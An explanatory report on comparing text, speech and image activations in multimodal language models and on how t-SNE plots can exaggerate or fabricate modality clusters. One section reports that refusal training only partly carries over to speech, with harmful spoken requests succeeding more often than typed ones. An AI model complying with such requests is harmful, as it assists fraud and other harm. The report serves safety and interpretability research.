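# t-SNE plots of last-token activations across layers: comparing text, speech and image inputs, and what the plots cannot show

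## What is a last-token activation, and why compare it across text, speech and images?

A multimodal language model accepts speech, images or video as well as text. The form of an input is its modality. Researchers can give such a model the same question as typed text, a recording or a picture of the words, and study what the modality changes inside the network. A common method is to run a few hundred questions in each form, save one vector of numbers per input at each of several layers, and plot the vectors with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. If the spoken and typed questions form separate clumps, people often take this to explain why the model behaves differently on speech.

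The vector they save is usually the last-token activation.

### From the prompt to the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer takes in one vector per token position and gives back one vector of the same length per position. The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its activation, or hidden state. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, write the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ as

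$$X_{SA} = X^l + SA(LN_1(X^l)), \qquad X^{l+1} = X_{SA} + FC_2(g(FC_1(LN_2(X_{SA}))))$$

Here $X^l$ holds the activations at all positions after layer $l$, each $LN$ is a rescaling, and $FC_1$ and $FC_2$ are matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function $g$ between them. $SA$ is self-attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. Both equations add to the existing activations, so an activation is a running total that each layer adds to.

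For self-attention, the layer computes three vectors from each activation: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets a weight, and each position receives the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)V$$

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $M$ is the causal mask. $M$ is 0 for a position itself and all earlier positions, and $-\infty$ for later positions, whose weights become exactly zero after the softmax. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the final position is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

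The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final position of the prompt. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation there into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "decision position" and defines it as the last valid prompt position after the chat template is applied, including the prefix that opens the assistant's turn. The last token is therefore normally a piece of formatting, identical for typed and spoken input, rather than the last word of the question. Before the first layer, the typed and spoken versions of "What is the capital of Peru?" have the same vector at that position (unless the model adds a position code to its token vectors). Any difference that appears there in later layers comes through attention.

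The information that attention brings to the last token doesn't have to come directly from the audio or image tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes audio and video, most of this information passes through the question tokens, which pick it up in the middle layers and pass it on later. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar two-step route for images. The route also depends on the task and the order of the prompt. In *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that audio models transcribe speech mainly by direct attention from the answer to the audio, but rely more on the route through the prompt text when they answer questions about a recording. If the typed question comes before the recording, as in the default set-up of *VocalGrad* (2026), the question tokens can't attend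 to the audio because of the attention mask.

*AudioLens* (2025) compares two adjacent positions in prompts such as "The speaker's gender is". In the final few layers, the last word, "is", usually carries more information about the answer than "gender" does.

### How speech and images get in

Sounds and pictures have no entry in the token table. The usual remedy adds two parts in front of the language model. An encoder, which is a separate network, turns the recording or image into a sequence of vectors. A projector then maps those vectors into the space of the language model's own token vectors. In the notation of Shukor and Cord,

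$$P = C(E_M(X_M)), \qquad T = E_T(X_T), \qquad O = LLM([P;T])$$

where $E_M$ is the encoder for modality $M$, $C$ the projector, $E_T$ the token table, and $[P;T]$ the two sequences end to end. From there on, everything goes through the same layers.

*Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first steps in how Qwen2-Audio, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in 2024, processes sound. The system resamples the sound to 16,000 samples a second and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. The result goes into an encoder initialised from the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, an OpenAI speech recogniser. After pooling, each output vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound, so a four-second question becomes about 100 vectors, while the same question typed might need ten tokens.

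The Whisper encoder has 32 layers and works with vectors of 1,280 numbers, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). The language model behind it, Qwen-7B, has another 32 layers and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Audio* (2023), which describes the previous version of the system. In the code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the projector converts between the two sizes with a single linear layer, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This layer has about 5.2 million of the model's 8.2 billion parameters. In the same code, the prompt contains a start marker, a run of placeholder tokens and an end marker, and the audio vectors replace the placeholders one for one.

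*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on refusals that includes a t-SNE plot of Qwen2-Audio, describes the model differently. Its appendix lists the smaller Whisper-base encoder and a two-layer projector, but also mentions a 32-layer audio encoder, which fits Whisper-large-v3. The technical report and the code are more reliable on this point.

Newer models keep the same design but use different components. Qwen3-Omni, the successor, has an encoder that its developers trained from scratch on roughly 20 million hours of audio, and it produces 12.5 vectors a second. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) gives both figures. Image models work the same way, with an encoder that typically produces one vector for each small patch of the picture.

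All of these use continuous features, so an audio vector can fall anywhere in the space of 4,096 dimensions. Other models use discrete audio tokens, and *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice in this group. In those models, an audio tokeniser converts sound into symbols from a fixed list, and the language model has a vector for each symbol, just as it has one for each word piece. An audio symbol is still not equivalent to the word it helps to represent, and the two kinds of token may lead to quite different activations in later layers.

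### What a difference between modalities can consist of

Suppose a researcher saves the last-token activations at one layer for 200 typed questions and for recordings of the same questions. The result is two sets of 200 points in 4,096 dimensions. If the sets differ systematically even though the content matches, there is a modality gap.

The simplest way for the clouds to differ is in their means. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of image and text vectors, defines the gap direction as the difference of the two centres,

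$$g = \mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{txt}}$$

and the same subtraction works for speech and text. But the clouds can share a centre and still differ in spread. Let the speech cloud be ten times as wide as the text cloud, around the same centre. Then $g$ is zero and no flat boundary separates the two cleanly, yet the distance from the centre would tell nearly every spoken question from a typed one. Something of this kind can happen in practice: Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, averaged activations over whole inputs and found speech and text growing closer in direction with depth while growing further apart in distance. Shape is a third possibility. One cloud may be a single blob and the other two blobs, or a long thin arc, with the same mean and the same overall spread.

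The differences a researcher can find therefore depend on the measure. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports both the length of the difference in means, $g$, and the accuracy of a linear classifier that sorts images from text. The classifier detects some differences that seem trivial judging by the length of $g$, because a small shift is enough to separate two clouds of points that are very thin in the direction of the shift.

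*Mind the Gap* (2022) introduced the term "modality gap" for models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for captions and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. The images and captions nevertheless occupied separate regions, even in models with random weights. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) modelled the gap as a constant vector plus random noise, so that subtracting the constant would leave only the noise. Last-token activations differ from CLIP's vectors because they come from one network rather than two, and from one position, which usually holds the same formatting token. Whether a constant offset also describes them has to be measured in each model.

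Some authors also use "modality gap" for a difference in performance. Hsu and colleagues use it for the drop in accuracy when a model gets a question as speech instead of text. This report uses the term only for the gap in activations. Using one name for both could suggest that the gap in activations explains the drop in accuracy, which is still an open question.

### Why the difference matters for safety

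Developers usually build an audio model by attaching an encoder to a language model that has already learned from text to refuse harmful requests. They hope the model will also refuse such requests when they are spoken. Peng and colleagues conclude that the refusals carry over only partly. Across 12 models, harmful requests with no trick in the wording succeeded 21.5% of the time as speech and 17.0% as text.

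A gap between the activations for typed and spoken requests could explain this. If training taught the later layers to react to harmful requests in the region where typed questions fall, spoken questions that fall elsewhere may not trigger the reaction. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument when they attribute the failure of a text-based safety method on speech to a "large distributional gap". The same concern applies to images that contain written instructions. This explanation is plausible, but it is a causal claim, so a plot of where the activations lie cannot settle it.

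### Four tools for going further

Researchers have four standard tools for testing such explanations, and one example can illustrate them all. Lin and colleagues pair harmful questions with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How can I make a fake bank statement?" and "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" Suppose a model refuses the first question when it is typed but answers it when it is spoken.

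A linear probe is a simple classifier, such as the linear or logistic regression that *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) mentions. A researcher trains it on activations to test whether they reveal some property. Here it would learn from many such pairs to tell the fraudulent requests from the honest ones. It might succeed on speech even though the model complies, because information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer.

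A steering vector is a direction $v$ that a researcher adds to a model's activations as it runs, changing $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this form. For example, a researcher could take the mean activation over requests that the model refuses and subtract the mean over requests that it answers. They could then add the result while the model processes the spoken question and see whether it refuses.

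Ablation removes a direction or a component. Removing a direction $\hat{v}$, scaled to length one, changes $h$ to $h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$. If the model then stops refusing the typed question, the refusal depended on that direction or on something that overlaps with it.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes how patching each layer in turn can locate the layers that matter for a behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a typed question but answers the same question when it is spoken. If copying the last-token activation at layer 15 of 32 from the typed run into the spoken run restores the refusal, that activation contains the information needed to produce it.

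Unlike a probe, the other three tools change the model's run, so they can provide evidence about causes. But *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that disturbing the activations can harm a model's fluency or reasoning, so a change in the answer may reflect general damage.

The t-SNE plot shows typed questions on the left and spoken ones on the right. A reader may want to conclude from this that the activations differ between the modalities, that the difference is large, and that it changes what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a real difference can be tiny compared with the ordinary variation among typed questions, and a large one can lie along directions that have no effect on the answer.

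## How does t-SNE turn thousands of dimensions into two?

The 200 typed and 200 spoken questions give 400 points in 4,096 dimensions, and no flat picture can preserve all the distances between them. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, while in 4,096 dimensions all 400 can. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton chose to keep near neighbours close together and accept errors in the long distances.

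t-SNE converts the distances between points in the original space into a table of affinities, weights that measure how strongly each pair counts as neighbours. It computes a second table from the points' positions in the plane, then moves those points until the second table resembles the first.

### Affinities in the original space

For each point $x_i$, t-SNE centres a Gaussian bell curve on the point, reads off its height at every other point, and divides by the total:

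$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The weights around each point add up to 1. They fall very fast with distance, to 0.0003 of the curve's peak at four widths ($4\sigma_i$).

Every point has its own width $\sigma_i$, and the user controls the widths through a single number, the perplexity:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

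If a point spreads its weight evenly over 30 others, its perplexity is exactly 30, so perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. The program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point the chosen perplexity. Points in dense regions get narrow curves and isolated points get wide ones, so the affinities record which points are near relative to the local spacing but lose most of the information about the spacing itself.

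The weights aren't symmetric. An outlier gives weight to its nearest points, but they may give almost none back. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The $p_{ij}$ sum to 1 over all pairs, and those involving any one point sum to more than $1/2n$, so even an outlier has a definite effect on the layout.

### The crowding problem and the heavy tail

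In the plane, t-SNE replaces the Gaussian with a curve that falls off much more slowly, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t":

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ on the page. The change addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, compared with four for the area of a disc. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have many more points at a moderate distance from it than the page can fit at that distance. If the map gets the short distances right, it must make the moderate ones much too long.

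Hinton and Roweis's 2002 predecessor to t-SNE used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space. Each pair of points that sat too far apart in the plane was then pulled slightly together. There were so many of these pairs that their combined pull squeezed the map towards its centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

The t-distribution has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, so it reaches the same low affinity at a longer distance. Suppose a pair should have one hundredth of the affinity of two points that coincide. With a Gaussian of the form $\exp(-d^2)$, the points should be 2.1 units apart on the plot. With the t-distribution, they should be 9.9 units apart. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore move far apart without creating a mismatch with their affinity in the data, which leaves white space around the groups. Because the white space comes partly from the shape of the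 t-distribution, its width is a poor measure of the gap in the data.

### The loss

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two tables with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss is zero when the tables agree and positive otherwise. Because each term carries the factor $p_{ij}$, the loss mostly penalises separating true neighbours. If two neighbours have $p = 0.19$ but are placed so far apart that $q = 0.01$, their term is $0.19 \ln 19$, or about 0.56. If two distant points have $p = 0.01$ but are placed so close together that $q = 0.19$, their term is about $-0.03$. This second mistake still raises the total loss, because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to 1 and the extra weight on this pair is taken from other pairs, but the increase is usually small.

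A rearrangement by Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, splits the loss into attraction and repulsion:

$$C = \text{const} - \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log w_{ij} + \log \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

The middle term falls when points with a high affinity move together, and the last term falls when any two points move apart, whether or not they are neighbours. Only this repulsion acts between two groups with no affinity for each other, and it is weak at long range. The loss therefore does little to determine which groups end up next to each other.

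### Moving the points

The program starts with all the points in a tiny cloud and moves them in small steps that lower the loss. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\,w_{ij}$$

and each step goes against it. (The pseudocode in the 2008 paper has a plus sign at this step; a working program subtracts.) If $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, point $i$ moves towards point $j$, and otherwise it moves away. Most programs also add momentum, a fraction of the previous step.

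In the first phase, called early exaggeration, the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 4 for the first 50 steps, and later programs use 12 for the first 250. The stronger attraction pulls neighbours into tight clusters with empty space between them, so the clusters can move past each other. The program then restores the original $p_{ij}$ values, and the clusters expand.

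t-SNE does not use labels. In a plot of typed and spoken questions, the researcher adds the colours after the algorithm has placed the points. The groups reflect whatever most affects the distances between activations, which may not be what the researcher meant to study. When van der Maaten and Hinton mapped ten photographs each of 40 people, some people's photographs split into two clusters, usually because the person faced a different way, wore glasses or had a different expression in some of them.

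### Four points by hand

Suppose two typed questions are 1 unit apart, two spoken questions are also 1 unit apart, and each typed question is 2 units from each spoken one. Four points can have these distances in three dimensions but not in a plane.

With the perplexity set to 2, each point needs a width of about 0.88, which makes the bell curve's height 0.528 at distance 1 and 0.078 at distance 2. For A, the heights for the other three points add up to 0.683, so B's share is 0.773 and C and D have about 0.114 each. A's share from B is also 0.773, so symmetrising only divides by four, which gives $p_{AB} = 0.193$ and $p_{AC} = p_{AD} = 0.028$.

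The example starts from a bad map, a rectangle with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (2, 1). It puts A closer to C than to B. The weights $w$ over all twelve ordered pairs sum to 3.467, which gives these affinities and forces.

| Pair | Squared distance on the page | $w$ | $q$ | $p$ | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 0.200 | 0.058 | 0.193 | pull of 0.217 towards B |
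| A–C | 1 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.028 | push of 0.232 away from C |
| A–D | 5 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.028 | push of 0.029 away from D |

With a step size of 1 and no momentum or exaggeration, A moves 0.19 to the right and 0.24 down. The other three points make mirror-image moves. The distance from A to B shrinks from 2 to 1.62, and the distance from A to C grows from 1 to 1.49. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36.

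The loss is exactly zero when A lies on top of B, C lies on top of D, and the two pairs are 2.41 apart. At that distance $w_{AC}$ is 0.147, which is the required ratio of 0.028 to 0.193. A map with zero loss matches the affinities but can still get the distances badly wrong. Here, the best possible map shows no distance between two questions that were half as far apart as the modalities. A Gaussian in the plane would also stack the pairs, but only 1.38 apart.

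### What the user chooses

van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50, and most programs default to 30. In our example each point would then have an effective 30 neighbours out of 399. Higher values emphasise larger structures. On artificial data with 15,500 points, Kobak and Berens raised the perplexity from 30 to 155; related clusters drew together and some of the fine detail disappeared. In a remark in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018), Arora, Hu and Kothari suggest a value close to the size of the clusters one expects, which for 200 typed and 200 spoken questions would be far above the default.

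When the perplexity reaches $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of points (for example, a perplexity of 30 with 31 points), every point is an equal neighbour of every other and the affinities contain no information. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that the loss is then lowest when all the points in the plot coincide.

Before running t-SNE, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions along which the data vary most. The 2008 experiments kept 30 directions. Kobak and Berens kept 50, mainly to save computing time, and found that this had little influence on the result, but they were studying gene activity in cells. With activations, it is worth checking whether the discarded directions include the difference between the modalities, since that difference may contribute little to the total variance.

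The remaining settings control the descent. scikit-learn's *TSNE*, the documentation for a widely used Python library, lists defaults of 1,000 steps and an exaggeration of 12. The library's default learning rate, or step size, is the number of points divided by 48, with a minimum of 50, which corresponds to 200 in libraries that omit the factor of 4 from the gradient.

The loss has many local minima, so the result also depends on where the points start. If they start at random, it depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. By default, scikit-learn now starts from the first two principal components. An older version, documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.TSNE*, started at random, and NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, still does. "t-SNE with default settings" can therefore mean either start, so a paper needs to name the library and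 version for anyone to reproduce its plot.

### How much the start matters

Kobak and Berens tested this on the same 15,500 artificial points, which formed 15 clusters in three larger families. With a random start, t-SNE showed the clusters but scattered them over the page regardless of family. For each cluster, they checked how many of its four nearest clusters in the data were still among its four nearest in the map. The average was 23% for t-SNE with a random start and 100% for a plain PCA plot. Starting t-SNE from the principal components markedly improved this score and preserved individual neighbours as well as a random start did.

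A related dispute concerned UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a newer method that also pulls neighbours together. In 2019 Becht and colleagues reported that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE. In 2021 Kobak and Linderman showed that, in this comparison, UMAP had started from an informative layout, computed with a method called Laplacian eigenmaps, and t-SNE from a random one. They ran both methods with both kinds of starting layout on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. In the table, the first score is the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the map. The second measures how closely maps of random subsamples agree with the map of the full dataset.

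| Method and start | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The points' starting positions explain most of the difference. But even the better t-SNE maps preserve distances only moderately well, and a layout can be highly reproducible without being accurate.

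Kobak and Berens argue that a random start imposes a structure on the map, as a PCA start does, but that this structure comes from the seed. They also note that their own recipe, which combines a PCA start with a high perplexity, can misplace small, very distinct clusters in the middle of the map, because these clusters contribute too little variance to stand out in the first two principal components.

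When t-SNE starts from random positions, the global layout of the plot may change with the seed. For modality plots, this matters most when there are more than two groups. Suppose a plot shows typed and spoken questions, each harmful or harmless, as four clumps. The harmful spoken questions may lie nearer to the harmful typed ones with one seed and nearer to the harmless spoken ones with another.

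### PCA and UMAP as alternatives

PCA can also draw the plot itself. It projects every point onto the two directions of greatest variance, and no other linear map to two dimensions keeps more of the variance (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). Unlike t-SNE, PCA gives the axes a fixed meaning and places new points with the same formula. But it loses local detail. In the artificial data of Kobak and Berens, PCA preserved practically none of each point's ten nearest neighbours, against 13% for t-SNE. A PCA plot also misses a gap between modalities that lies outside the top two directions. UMAP is closer to t-SNE, but it pushes each point away from a few randomly chosen points at a time instead of from all of them. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculate that this sampling drastically weakens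 the repulsion, so UMAP doesn't reproduce its own table of similarities. When they gave it an already two-dimensional ring of 1,000 points, it squeezed the band almost to a line. UMAP clusters tend to be denser than t-SNE clusters, with more white space between them, but a wider gap in a UMAP plot is not evidence of a wider gap in the data.

### When real clusters are sure to appear

If the data contain well-separated clusters, will t-SNE show them? Under certain conditions there are proofs that it will. The first came from Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*. They assume that points in the same cluster have affinities above a minimum, that the map starts inside a small square, and that the exaggeration $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ satisfy

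$$\frac{1}{100} \le \alpha h \sum_{j \text{ in the cluster of } i} p_{ij} \le \frac{9}{10}$$

Then each cluster shrinks exponentially during early exaggeration, to a size that depends on how much affinity its points have with other clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger recommend $\alpha \approx n/10$ and $h \approx 1$, and add that the usual values of 12 and 200 also work up to roughly 20,000 points. But with the usual values, the inequality also requires a minimum number of points. In well-clustered data the sum is about $1/n$, so the middle expression is about $2{,}400/n$, which exceeds 9/10 below some 2,700 points. For 400 questions it is 6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good plot, though the plot may still come out well.

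Clusters that shrink could still overlap. Arora and colleagues rule this out by tracking the centre of each cluster. They assume that cluster sizes don't differ too much, that distances within a cluster are close to a single value, and that distances between clusters are somewhat larger. Then, with at least 99% probability, any two points in the same cluster end up at most half as far from each other as from any point in another cluster.

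Two groups of points can form separate clumps in a t-SNE plot even when their centres are close together relative to their spread. For round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a typical point lies about $d^{1/2}$ from its own centre. In 4,096 dimensions, these distances are 8 and 64, so a shift between modalities of an eighth of the cloud's radius could be enough to produce two clumps.

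t-SNE can also separate two clouds that have the same centre. Arora and colleagues prove that if both clouds are round Gaussians and one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE shows nearly all of the narrower one as a distinct cluster. A visible clump of typed questions therefore doesn't imply that the average activation differs between text and speech.

These results also assume unusual settings. Arora and colleagues set the width of each bell curve from the distance to the nearest neighbour, not from a perplexity. For $k$ clusters, their exaggeration must be much larger than $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and much smaller than $n$. With two clusters and 400 points, $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ is about 480, which already exceeds $n$, so no value qualifies. The theorem applies as the number of points grows very large, and it covers only the map at the end of early exaggeration. A published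 plot shows the map after several hundred more steps, and in Li and Mossel's experiments the two maps differed considerably.

The guarantees all assume clustered data and describe the resulting plot. Readers have to infer the structure of the data from the plot, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation.

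## When do t-SNE clusters misrepresent the data?

The proof by Bergam and colleagues relies on a property that Lee and Verleysen studied in 2011. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in a dataset does not change the t-SNE plot.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Write $d_{ij}^2$ for the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, and replace it with $d_{ij}^2 + C$ for every pair. The affinity becomes

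$$p'_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ multiplies the top and every term of the bottom, so it cancels. It cancels at any width, which means that the search for the chosen perplexity ends at the same $\sigma_i$ as before. The whole table of affinities stays the same, and so does the loss of every possible map. From the same starting layout, the program takes the same steps. (A PCA start can differ slightly, because the constant changes the relative spread of the first two components.)

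A dataset with the new distances always exists. We can construct one by giving each point its own extra axis and moving the point $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it. Any two points then differ on two of the new axes, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. The $n$ new points never need more than $n-1$ dimensions, so the points for 400 questions fit in 4,096 dimensions.

Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because the widths $\sigma_i$ scale in proportion. Together, the two operations can make all the distances in a dataset almost equal without changing its plot.

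In the worked example, the squared distances between the four questions were 1 within a modality and 4 between modalities. Adding 96 to each gives 97 and 100, so the distances are now almost equal, at 9.85 and 10. The best map still puts the typed questions on one spot and the spoken questions on another, 2.41 units away.

The silhouette score measures what has changed. For each point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other points in its group, and $b(i)$ its mean distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is the average over all points of

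$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight groups that are far apart, 0 when the groups are no further apart than their own members, and negative when points are closer to another group than to their own. Adding the constant lowers the four questions' score from 0.5 to 0.015, but the map's score is 1 in both cases.

### What the shift implies for a plot

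Bergam and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Take any dataset $X$, divided into clusters of at least two points, and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Then there is another dataset $X_\epsilon$ whose average silhouette score is

$$\bar{S}(X_\epsilon) = \epsilon \cdot \bar{S}(X)$$

and for which t-SNE has exactly the same stationary maps, at every perplexity. (A stationary map is one where the gradient is zero, so the descent can stop there.) For two groups of equal size, a single map with a perfect score of 1 is stationary, and even optimal, for datasets with every score between 0 and 1. White space in the plot therefore can't tell a reader how well separated the data are.

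They also built such an impostor from PBMC3k, a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 single cells, each represented by a point in 50 dimensions. They shrank the squared distances between the points, added a constant and computed new points with the resulting distances. The two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less distinct. The impostor preserved the order of the distances, so every cell kept the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on.

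The constant cancels exactly only if t-SNE receives the full data. If PCA reduces the data first, the cancellation is incomplete. But in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for datasets with very different silhouette scores. UMAP also produced similar clusters for the single-cell data and its impostor, though in different positions.

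The same trick works in reverse, to get different plots from almost identical data. Choose any two maps that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points, however different they look. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there are datasets $X$ and $X'$ that have these maps as stationary points and satisfy

$$1 - \epsilon \le \frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\|x'_i - x'_j\|^2} \le 1 + \epsilon$$

for every pair. To construct them, start from data that produce each map and make all the distances nearly equal, as above. Both datasets end up close to a regular simplex, the arrangement in which every point is equally far from every other. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points in this arrangement and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, which was enough to produce strikingly different plots. They chose the changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that random noise would have the same effect.

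### One added point, and outliers

A single extra point can also hide a real difference. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The same happened with samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

In high dimensions, points scatter in nearly perpendicular directions from the mean, so any two of them are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the mean. A point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and accounts for a large share of their affinity, especially at low perplexity. A researcher could cause this by accident, for instance by adding the average activation to the data as a reference marker before running t-SNE.

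A similar effect occurred in text embeddings, the vectors that the language model RoBERTa computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points placed between the topics halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. But adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact.

t-SNE is insensitive to outliers because every point has a minimum total affinity, however remote it is. If the map put the point very far away, its affinity there would be too low, and the attraction would pull it back. Bergam and colleagues define an outlier number $\alpha$ as the width of the gap between one point and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that for large $n$, no stationary map has an $\alpha$ above about 3.27, even if $\alpha$ is a million in the data. In their experiments the maps seldom exceeded 0.2. In a set of 5,050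 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. In a modality plot, a corrupted recording with an extreme activation could sit unnoticed at the edge of the speech cluster.

### An example with 4,096 dimensions

The impostor datasets are artificial, but high-dimensional noise alone produces nearly the same situation. Suppose the activations for 200 typed questions scatter around one mean and those for 200 spoken questions scatter around another, at a distance of 16 from the first. The noise is independent, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions.

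Two typed questions differ in each dimension by a random amount with variance 2, so their squared distance averages $2 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$. For a typed and a spoken question, the shift between the means adds $16^2 = 256$, for a total of 8,448. The distances are about 90.5 and 91.9, a difference of only 1.6%, so the silhouette score is about 0.015.

The 8,192 is common to all pairs, so it has no effect on the affinities, and only the 256 matters. With an illustrative kernel width of $2\sigma^2 = 100$, the ratio of a typical affinity between the groups to a typical one within a group is

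$$\frac{e^{-8448/100}}{e^{-8192/100}} = e^{-2.56} \approx \frac{1}{13}$$

A 1.6% difference in distance has become a 13-fold difference in affinity. The 200 spoken questions together receive only about 7% of a typed question's affinity, so t-SNE is likely to draw two separate clusters. Bergam and colleagues ran a similar test with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the plots stayed much the same.

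The groups in this example really do differ. They are 16 standard deviations apart along the line through their means, and a boundary halfway between them would sort almost every question correctly. But this gap is small compared with the typical distance between two typed questions, and the plot exaggerates it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers would differ, but a clean split in the plot could still come from a similarly small gap.

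### Clusters that aren't in the data

In the example, t-SNE exaggerates a difference that exists, but it can also split data that have no groups. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, repeated an earlier experiment with 2,000 points spread uniformly along a straight line in three dimensions. At a perplexity of 5, t-SNE cut the line into many pieces, and the cuts moved when the starting layout changed. They also ran t-SNE from nine random starts on a square grid of 400 points, at a perplexity of 4. Two of the maps twisted the grid into two well-separated pieces, and all nine had smaller splits.

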